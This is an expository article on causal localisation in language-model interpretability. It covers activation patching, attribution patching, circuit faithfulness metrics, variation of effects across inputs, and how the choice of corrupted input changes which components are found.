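# How far the causal localisation of model components depends on the choice of input

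## How researchers locate a behaviour inside a model

In causal localisation, researchers change the activity of one internal part of a trained neural network, let the network finish its computation, and measure how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, they count that part among those responsible for the behaviour. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal computations. Most of the work discussed here concerns language models. Every causal localisation experiment needs an input, and nearly all need a second input for comparison.

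### Components, edges and circuits

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that later localisation work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's initial vector. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the initial vector and the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

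A layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, built from simple units called neurons). An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier tokens and adding the result to the stream at the current one. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components, meaning parts of the model that a researcher can intervene on. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which researchers have done much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

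Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's output reaches every component in later layers. Each of these connections is called an edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are far more edges than components, partly because edges are counted for pairs of components, and partly because each attention head has separate edges for its three inputs: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it passes on.

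Components and edges together form a graph that runs from the input tokens to the logits. A circuit is a small subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one grammatical behaviour of GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. A circuit is often defined as the smallest subgraph that can produce the behaviour, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically test whether their circuit is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest.

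### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. The idea entered language-model research through *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which treats neurons and attention heads as intermediate causes between input and output, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which calls the same operation an interchange intervention.

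In a toy example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that one internal unit holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5 that unit should hold 4, and on 4, 5, 6 it should hold 9. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the first input but overwrites the unit with its value from the second. If the suspicion is right, the output changes from 9 to 14, because the network now adds 9 and 5.

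In a language model, the same experiment starts from a pair of sentences. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a pair from indirect object identification (IOI), the behaviour that Wang and colleagues studied. The clean input is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted input changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John".

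1. Clean run. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, stores the activations, and records the logit difference: the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For GPT-2 small it is about 3.
2. Corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and again stores the activations. The same difference is now negative, since the model favours "John".
3. Patched run. The researcher runs the model on one of the two inputs, overwrites a single activation with the stored value from the other, and lets all later layers compute as usual. The logit difference at the end shows how far that one replacement pushed the answer.

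The researcher repeats the third step for every component of interest. Nanda patched the whole residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second occurrence of the subject restored the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token of the sentence. Patches on the words before the changed name could not have any effect, because the two sentences are identical up to that point.

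Heimersheim and Nanda describe two advantages of using the logit difference as the measure. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because it registers only that a name should come next, does not change the difference. The difference is also almost linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. This is not true of probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

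For a single pair of inputs, the definition of a component's effect in Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, comes to this:

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here e is a component or an edge, x is the clean input, x_corr is the corrupted input, M_e(x) is the activation of e on x, and Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The first term is the value of Y when the model runs on the clean input but e alone has the value it would take on the corrupted input. The second term is the value of Y on the ordinary clean run. If the clean logit difference is 3 and patching a head lowers it to 1, the per-input effect of that head is 1 − 3 = −2. A negative value means that the head supports the behaviour. Some heads have positive values, which means that the model would do better without them on that pair.

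The formula for a per-input effect uses two inputs. The clean input sets the state of the rest of the network, and the corrupted input supplies the component's replacement value. The effect therefore depends on both the component and the pair of inputs, so the same head can score high on one pair and near zero on another. Different corrupted inputs also reveal different things about how the model processes the same clean sentence.

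Patching a single edge changes the input to only one later component, whereas patching a head's output changes the input to all of them. Wang and colleagues introduced a version of edge patching, called path patching, and used it to find which heads affect the output directly and which act through other heads.

### Breaking the behaviour and restoring it

The formula puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the component's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse. It puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that value is sufficient on its own to restore the behaviour. Nanda's experiment on the residual stream used denoising.

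Researchers usually report denoising results on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) subtract the corrupted logit difference from the patched one, then divide by the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one. If the clean value is 3, the corrupted value is −3 and the patched value is 0, the restored share is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5.

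Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted input consists of random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, because corrupting either one destroys the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover the answer, because its clean value already includes the effect of the earlier components. Restoring only the head isn't enough, because the neuron needs both words and the second is still wrong. When two components can substitute for each other, the pattern reverses and denoising finds more components than noising does.

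Nanda's earlier write-up treated showing that a component is sufficient for a behaviour as much stronger evidence than showing that it merely matters. The later guide, written with Heimersheim, is more balanced, on the grounds that the better direction for patching depends on how the components combine, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and assigns a probability to "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three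 times that of the model's token vectors. This removes some of the information about the subject, so the model will probably answer wrongly. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. The corrupted input in this procedure is the noised prompt, which changes with the noise level and with each draw of noise.

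### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching is slow. For one pair of inputs it takes a separate run of the model for every edge, and then the same again for the next pair. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces all these runs with an estimate from calculus, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a method for finding circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP). Take an edge from component u to component v. Let z be the output of u in the clean run and z_corr its output in the corrupted run. A backward pass through the network gives the gradient g, which is the rate at which the output measure changes when the input of v changes slightly. The estimated effect of the edge is

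(z_corr − z) · g

which multiplies the actual change in the activation by the slope at the starting point. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimate for every edge at once.

EAP's estimate would be exact if the output changed linearly as the activation moved from its clean to its corrupted value, but often it does not. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with true patching effects on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of Python functions. They found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate the effects. A worse failure occurs when the slope is zero at the clean input, because EAP then scores the edge at zero even if the full replacement would change the output considerably.

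Hanna and colleagues designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with that failure. The method measures the slope at several blends of the corrupted and clean input vectors, five in their experiments, and puts the average slope in place of g. On all six tasks they tried, the correlation with true patching effects was above 0.8 and higher than EAP's. The total error was not consistently smaller, though, and the gain seems to come mainly from better scores for the few edges that matter most. Both methods estimate what happens when a corrupted activation enters a clean run. Méloux and colleagues describe them as measuring restoration, but the formulas in the original papers go the other way. (Nanda's first version did take its gradient in the corrupted run.)

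To get from scores to a circuit, researchers average the scores over a dataset of clean and corrupted pairs, called the discovery set. They then rank the edges by absolute size, so that edges that work against the behaviour can also be included, and keep the top n, where n is their choice. Hanna and colleagues obtained more faithful circuits by adding edges through a greedy search than by taking the top n. With both methods, they then deleted components that were left without a path from the input or to the output. On one task, these deletions removed all of EAP's top 100 edges, and even all of its top 200.

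### Faithfulness and overlap

A researcher who proposes a circuit is claiming that the rest of the model hardly matters for the behaviour, and faithfulness measures how well that claim holds. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on clean inputs but gives every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted run. Let b be the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ its score on corrupted inputs, and m its score when only the circuit is left clean. Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness as (m − b′) / (b − b′). If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on clean inputs and −3 on corrupted ones, and the circuit reaches 2.1, its faithfulness is 5.1 / 6 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1 to 2% of the edges.

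Other papers compute the score somewhat differently. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, and compared the result directly with the full model. The 26 heads in their circuit gave a mean logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Under either definition, the score depends on the test inputs and the replacement values, as the per-input effect does.

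Jaccard overlap compares two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have 140 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 60 / 140, or about 0.43, even though each contains 60% of the other. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found for unrelated tasks often had edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15. The measure gives every edge the same weight, so losing a marginal edge lowers the overlap as much as losing an essential one.

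### The three standard test tasks

Three tasks recur in this literature. Each has a short prompt, a clear right answer and an obvious way to make a corrupted version of the prompt. The table shows the tasks as Hanna and colleagues used them in 2024.

| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave …" | The second "John" becomes a third name, such as "Sally" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
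| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | 1741 becomes 1701 | Probability of end years above 41 minus probability of the rest |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that do not |

Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates, fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Corrupted inputs differ between studies even within this task. Nanda swapped the roles of the two names, Hanna and colleagues brought in a third name, and Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names.

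The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). It uses a single template, with 120 possible nouns in place of "war" and start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. The corrupted start year ends in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the start year will now favour nearly all years, including the wrong ones. On clean inputs, GPT-2 small reaches a probability difference of 81.7%. The circuit consists of a few attention heads that attend to the start year and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the later years. When the circuit receives clean input and the rest of the model receives corrupted input, the difference falls only to 72.7%. When only the circuit receives corrupted input, the difference drops to −36.6%, so in this case there is evidence that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary.

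Linguists and computer scientists had long tested language models on subject-verb agreement before circuit research began, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the form of the verb. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) revised the method to cover many verbs at once, and Hanna and colleagues drew 2,000 examples with varied sentence structures from that work. *Beyond Patching* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method on pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", using 14 grammatical patterns and about 1,100 verb pairs. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, generated only pairs of singular and plural nouns. The subject-verb agreement circuits reported in two papers can therefore come from quite different sentences.

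### What changes when the inputs change

A published circuit thus depends on which clean sentences the researchers chose, how they corrupted them, whether they calculated the edge scores exactly or estimated them, and what cutoff they applied to the averaged scores. Suppose that another researcher repeats the procedure on the same model with other sentences and gets a circuit whose overlap with the first is 0.4. The model may use different components for different sentences. It may instead use the same components throughout, while the gradient estimate or the small number of examples distorts the ranking of edges. Or the new corrupted sentences may differ from the clean ones in another respect, in which case the two experiments tested different things. These explanations call for different remedies, and the overlap figure alone is not enough to distinguish them.

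## How much a component's effect varies from one input to the next

A component has one effect for each pair of clean and corrupted inputs in a dataset, so its effects have a spread as well as a mean. Suppose a researcher patches one attention head on four pairs of sentences and records how far the logit difference falls each time: 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1. (A fall counts as positive here, which reverses the sign of S, so a positive number means that the head supports the behaviour.) The mean effect is 0.6, and the four values differ from it by 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.7. The mean of the squared differences is 0.245, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.49. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, or about 0.82 for this head.

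The coefficient of variation has no unit, so it can be used to compare an edge that moves the logit difference by 0.01 with a head that moves it by 2. If effects followed a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.5 would mean that about 2% of inputs have an effect with the opposite sign to the mean, and a coefficient of 1 would mean that about 16% do. The coefficient is unreliable when the mean is close to zero. A head with an effect of 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half has an infinite coefficient, and an edge that does almost nothing on any input can have a very large one.

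### One answer and answers in general

The claim that a head caused a particular answer differs from the claim that it generally causes such answers, as the four sentences show. On the first sentence, the head clearly contributed to the answer, relative to the corrupted input that the researcher chose. On the fourth, the model would have done slightly better without the head. The general claim is still true of the four sentences taken together, although none of them has an effect of 0.6.

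*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. A claim about a single answer is counterfactual, since it concerns what would have happened in that case if one thing had been different, while a claim about answers in general concerns the average effect of an intervention over some population. In medicine the single case is harder, because nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug. With a neural network, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which answers the counterfactual question for that pair of inputs, but it is harder to show that the result holds for other prompts.

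### Exact effects in GPT-2 small

Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small for each input, which by their count takes about 65,000 forward passes per sentence pair. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. When they scored edges with edge attribution patching (EAP) instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

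The paper is inconsistent about which tasks the exact runs covered. The main text restricts them to IOI, but the caption of the results figure refers to the greater-than task. An appendix has a matching figure for IOI, and the list of limitations mentions both tasks. Most likely, the team ran both and the main figure shows greater-than. Either way, the exact measurements come only from GPT-2 small, and the evidence for larger models is based on approximate scores.

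Exact effects make it possible to separate real variation from estimation noise. For a fixed pair of inputs, an exact patch gives the same number every time, so any spread across pairs must come from how the model treats different inputs. An EAP score is the true effect S plus an error, and its variance has three parts:

Var(EAP score) = Var(S) + Var(error) + 2 Cov(S, error)

EAP scores alone give only the total on the left. The exact runs give the first term on the right, which is far from zero, so some of the disagreement between circuits found on different sentences could remain even with a perfect estimator.

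It is less clear how much variation EAP adds. Méloux and colleagues describe its error as noise on top of the natural variation, but they also report that EAP scores generally have a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than exact effects. Independent noise would have raised the standard deviation, so the errors must partly cancel the true effects, as they would if EAP gave scores near zero on inputs where the gradient vanishes. The coefficient of variation rises because the mean shrinks more than the standard deviation does, so the gap between 0.5 and 1 does not measure the added noise. Measuring it would require comparing the exact and estimated effects input by input, which they leave to future work.

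The size of an edge's effect can change a great deal between sentences while the same edges stay at the top of the ranking, so a coefficient of variation of 0.5 in the exact effects does not show that the model uses different edges for different sentences. For example, an edge might always supply one fifth of the behaviour. If the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 5 in one sentence and by 2 in another, the edge's effect is 1.0 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and its coefficient of variation equals that of the behaviour.

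### Which components recur across inputs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) came closer to measuring whether the same components stay at the top. It covered six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and the easy and hard parts of a school science exam called ARC. Li and Subramani ran these tasks on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and another 200 to test them.

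Li and Subramani build a circuit for each example by scoring all the units in the model on that example and keeping the top 10%. The task circuit is the set of units that appear in at least 50% of the 1,000 individual circuits. Their measure of consistency, reuse, is the share of an individual circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over examples. They do this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model). They repeat everything with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one.

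Li and Subramani use two further measures of what the task circuit does. For necessity, they take the accuracy lost when they set the circuit's activations to zero, subtract the accuracy lost when they do the same to a random set of components of the same size and make-up, and divide the result by the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove the circuits of the other five tasks.

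| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

When EAP-IG is used to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks, nearly nine tenths of a typical circuit recurs in at least half of the examples. This is compatible with the spread that Méloux and colleagues found, since a component's effect can vary twofold without the component leaving the top 10%. Mean reuse falls to 60.8% when components must appear in at least 85% of examples, and to 38.5% when they must appear in every one.

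About 96% of the neurons in a typical circuit do not recur across inputs. Some of this may be estimation noise, because the neuron scores come from gradients on single examples and there is no exact run to compare them with. A circuit containing 10% of neurons also has at least 23,000 of them, many with scores close to the cutoff. But Li and Subramani found much lower reuse for neurons than for components at every circuit size they tried, down to 1%, so these weak neurons cannot fully explain the low reuse. Removing the few neurons that do recur eliminates about half of the model's accuracy, on top of the loss from removing a random set of neurons, and harms their own task far more than other tasks.

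### Whether recurrence is evidence of localisation

The coarse circuits recur across the examples of a task, but also across different tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing the circuit for a science exam harms addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. The component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an overlap of 0.23. On these figures, changing the scoring method alters a circuit more than changing the task does.

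High reuse can be weak evidence that examples share a circuit, as the Gemma 2 models show. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a 10% circuit has room for 24 components. Under EAP-IG, the MLP blocks score higher than nearly all the heads, and on IOI an individual circuit contains about 22 of them. If those 22 blocks were chosen at random for each example, each block would still appear in about 85% of the circuits, all 26 would pass the 50% threshold, and reuse would be at least 22/24, or 92%. The measured reuse for this model ranges from 91% to 100%. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical, although the tasks have little in common.

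Zeroing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin its performance on any task, which could hide real differences among the remaining components. Li and Subramani checked for this by splitting each pair of circuits into a shared part and a part exclusive to each task, then removing each part separately. Removing a part exclusive to one task generally damaged the other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where it took away 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The results also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages over corrupted inputs instead of zeros, with a specificity gap under EAP-IG of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

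Recurrence can come before the ability to do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through ten training checkpoints. With a 95% threshold, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and then declined. But the model was near chance on addition, the colour question and the science exams for most of the main training run of roughly 4 trillion tokens, so the components that recurred early cannot have been carrying out those tasks.

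A head or block must matter across many inputs to support the claim that it generally causes a certain kind of answer. But components that every computation passes through would also recur. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. One of the three heads sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the digits in addition and to the names in IOI, so it recurs in both circuits while carrying different signals. Li and Subramani suggest that such shared components may be reusable machinery, worth studying for its own sake. That would make them causally important, but a researcher would learn little from them about where the model does addition. Locating addition requires a circuit whose removal harms addition more than other tasks, and only the neuron circuits in this study clearly pass that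 test.

A unit between the neuron and the block might have both properties. Li and Subramani tried the learned features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few active features out of many thousands. In Gemma 2 2B, mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with similar specificity. On IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the natural log of the correct name's probability by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because each example's top 10% contains roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, several times as many as the shared set. Still, the shared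 features are a poor candidate for where the model chooses the name, because removing them caused no errors.

### Faithfulness on single prompts

Whole circuits can also vary across inputs, reproducing the model's behaviour on average but failing on particular sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues prompt by prompt and found it faithful on average but not on many single prompts. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50% in faithfulness, and there were several extreme outliers. Miller and colleagues considered this a defect, arguing that if a circuit scores far above 100% on some prompts and below 0% on others, its good average comes partly from errors that cancel out.

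Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, defend the circuits and blame the measure. They write Q for the size of the behaviour, the clean score minus the corrupted one, and measure unfaithfulness, the distance of the usual faithfulness ratio from 1:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

U can be large even when the circuit's error is small, because calculating U involves dividing by the model's Q, which can be close to zero. Suppose that on one sentence Q is 0.8 for the model and 0.72 for the circuit. The circuit is off by 0.08, the ratio is 0.9, and U is 0.1. On another sentence the circuit is also off by 0.08, but Q is 0.004 for the model and 0.084 for the circuit, so the ratio is 21 and U is 20.

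Wu and colleagues observed a score of about 20 in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, using prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". Most of the other prompts had low scores. Averaging could have explained the difference, since a circuit built from mean scores could suit some sentences and not others. To rule this out, they extracted a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, and the extreme values remained. The worst prompt's score also varied erratically with the size of its circuit. It was 0.267 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger number. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by chance, then stop matching it as edges are added. In their analysis, Wu and colleagues therefore gave each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger one.

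Two correlations support their account. Prompts with a small Q tended to have high unfaithfulness, but the gap between circuit and model before dividing by Q tended to grow with Q. So the prompts with the highest unfaithfulness scores were not the ones on which the circuit's output was furthest from the model's. Wu and colleagues checked these trends on all three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small language model. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant. On the greater-than task, the gap first rose and then fell as Q increased, so they left out the prompts with the largest Q when testing that trend.

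They also explain why a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of a weak behaviour. Under their scoring method, the scores of any set of edges that forms a complete cut through the network add up to Q. When they compared prompts with the same sentence pattern, they found that a larger Q came mostly from higher scores on the edges that were already important, while the scores of the many minor edges changed little. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose ten main edges contribute 0.08 each on one prompt and the minor edges contribute 0.1 in total. The ten edges then account for 0.8 out of 0.9, or 89%. If the main edges contribute only 0.005 each on a weaker prompt and the minor edges still contribute 0.1 in total, the same ten edges account for 0.05 out of 0.15, or 33%. This suggests that some of the spread in the exact edge effects measured by Méloux and colleagues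 comes from how strongly the model responds to each sentence.

### Whether the variation is benign

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation in faithfulness across prompts is "largely benign". This is convincing for the most extreme scores. A U of 20 does not indicate a huge error when the model barely prefers one answer, and ranking circuits from different prompts by such scores would be a mistake.

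The same problem can affect a whole test set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness can differ when only the test prompts change, with 200 prompts in each test set. The median across datasets is 5.6 percentage points. On one dataset, about boxes of two colours, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores almost the same with an empty circuit as with the full network. This makes the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero, and the two measurements can differ by about 122 points.

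Selective contribution scaling, however, does not fully explain the extreme values. If all the edges push in the same direction, as in the example with ten main edges, a circuit can capture anything from none to all of the behaviour, so U cannot exceed 1. A value of 20 requires edges that push in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the circuit's edges would contribute 0.084 and the edges outside it about −0.080, leaving the model with 0.004. The model is undecided on such a sentence because these two influences nearly cancel. The circuit contains only one of them, so it does not fully explain why the model is undecided, even though its error in the output is small.

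Small denominators are also unlikely to explain the earlier findings on IOI. GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 on that task, so only a few prompts should have a Q close to zero. Those few prompts could account for the outliers that Miller and colleagues found, but probably not for a range of up to 50% in the middle half of the prompts.

Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total Q over all prompts by the model's total Q, instead of averaging the ratios of the separate prompts. This keeps a few weak prompts from dominating the result, but errors on different prompts can again cancel out. For the two sentences where the model's Q is 0.8 and 0.004, the circuit's values are 0.72 and 0.084. Both pairs sum to 0.804, so the combined unfaithfulness is zero even though the circuit is off by 0.08 on each sentence. The average of the two separate scores is about 10, which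 is no more informative. Reporting the difference between the circuit's Q and the model's Q for each prompt, alongside the ratio, would avoid both problems.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues took the circuit that GPT-2 uses for one subject-verb agreement prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", and tested it on another with a different structure, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gives the correct verb forms a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect ones, and the prompt's own circuit gives them a probability 0.07 higher. With the circuit from the first prompt, the incorrect forms are more probable by 0.22. The two circuits have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.13.

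## What the corrupted input decides

A researcher can keep the clean sentence, change only the corrupted one, and get a different set of components. One reason follows from the formula for a per-input effect. If component e has the same activation on both inputs, the patched run is identical to the clean run and

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x)) − Y(x, M_e(x)) = 0

no matter how much the model relies on e. Denoising gives zero for the same reason. Patching can therefore find only components whose activity differs between the two inputs.

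Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden, but not a component that represents only that the answer is a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", they suggest pairing it with an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, and with "The Louvre is in" to find where it processes the landmark.

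However, a difference in activity does not guarantee an effect. The component may not influence the answer, or another component may take its place.

### Three corruptions of one sentence

One clean input begins "John and Mary went to the store" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The table shows three ways to corrupt this input, adapted from a longer list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

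| Corruption | Names in order | What stays the same | What patching cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The first name recurs, so the answer is still the name in second place | A head that registers only which position holds the repeated name |
| Replace the repeated name with a new one | John, Mary, Alice | The two names in the first clause, and everything the model computes before the third name | A component that represents only the names in the first clause |
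| Replace all the names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | The sentence pattern, and the fact that a name should come next | A component that registers only that a name is due |

Many heads carry several kinds of information, and patching measures the effect of only the information that the corruption changes. None of the three corruptions would reveal a component whose only role is to make the model predict a name. Finding one would require a corrupted sentence in which the next word should be some other kind of word. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what each component does, and a wide range of changes for confirming that a circuit is complete.

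Zhang and Nanda tested two corruptions on 500 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. They restored one head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected seven heads. These included three of the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, but only one of the three Name Mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and left the third alone, they detected all three Name Movers and two heads that work against the right answer, but no S-Inhibition heads. Of the nine heads detected in total, three were detected with both corruptions.

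The S-Inhibition heads must have behaved differently on the clean sentence and on the one with random names, since no name recurs in the corrupted version. They probably went undetected because restoring one of them only helps the Name Movers attend to the right position, and "Mary" is no longer there to copy. Denoising can reveal a component only if the corrupted sentence still contains whatever else the component needs in order to affect the output.

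### Noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda conducted the first systematic study of how to corrupt the input. They compared the Gaussian noise used in causal tracing with token replacement, which swaps a word or name for a similar one. They used the same noise strength as Meng and colleagues.

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and the model GPT-2 XL, with five neighbouring MLP blocks restored at a time. When noise corrupted the prompts, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was hardly visible. In tests that restored different numbers of blocks together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate how localised a computation is.

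On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, the two methods found the same heads except for one that only noise detected. With the probability of the right name as the measure, noise missed two heads that token replacement found. It also gave a negative effect to head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0), which helps with the task according to Wang and colleagues. In Zhang and Nanda's results for the greater-than task with the logit difference, each method found five helpful heads, and three were the same. Their description of the two sets of heads on this task as mostly disjoint is therefore somewhat too strong for this measure. Noise also found three harmful heads with the logit difference, and token replacement found none.

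Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into internal states unlike any it had in training. Their evidence comes from the Name Movers, which on clean IOI sentences give 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces another ordinary IOI sentence, and the Name Movers attend to the other name. With noise on that token instead, they give 26% of their attention to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-Inhibition heads, which largely determine where the Name Movers attend. This recovered the entire logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full restoration), but only 0.49 after noise.

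The split attention is weak evidence, because it would be expected even if the noise removed only the information about which name is repeated. The failed restoration is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the noise also damaged something else. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative, but they recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists.

Token replacement does not fully solve the problem either. The corrupted sentence is ordinary, but in the patched run one component has its value from one sentence while the rest of the network processes another, a combination the model may never have encountered. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention move a network's internal states outside their natural range. This can be harmless or distort the result, depending on how the network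 responds.

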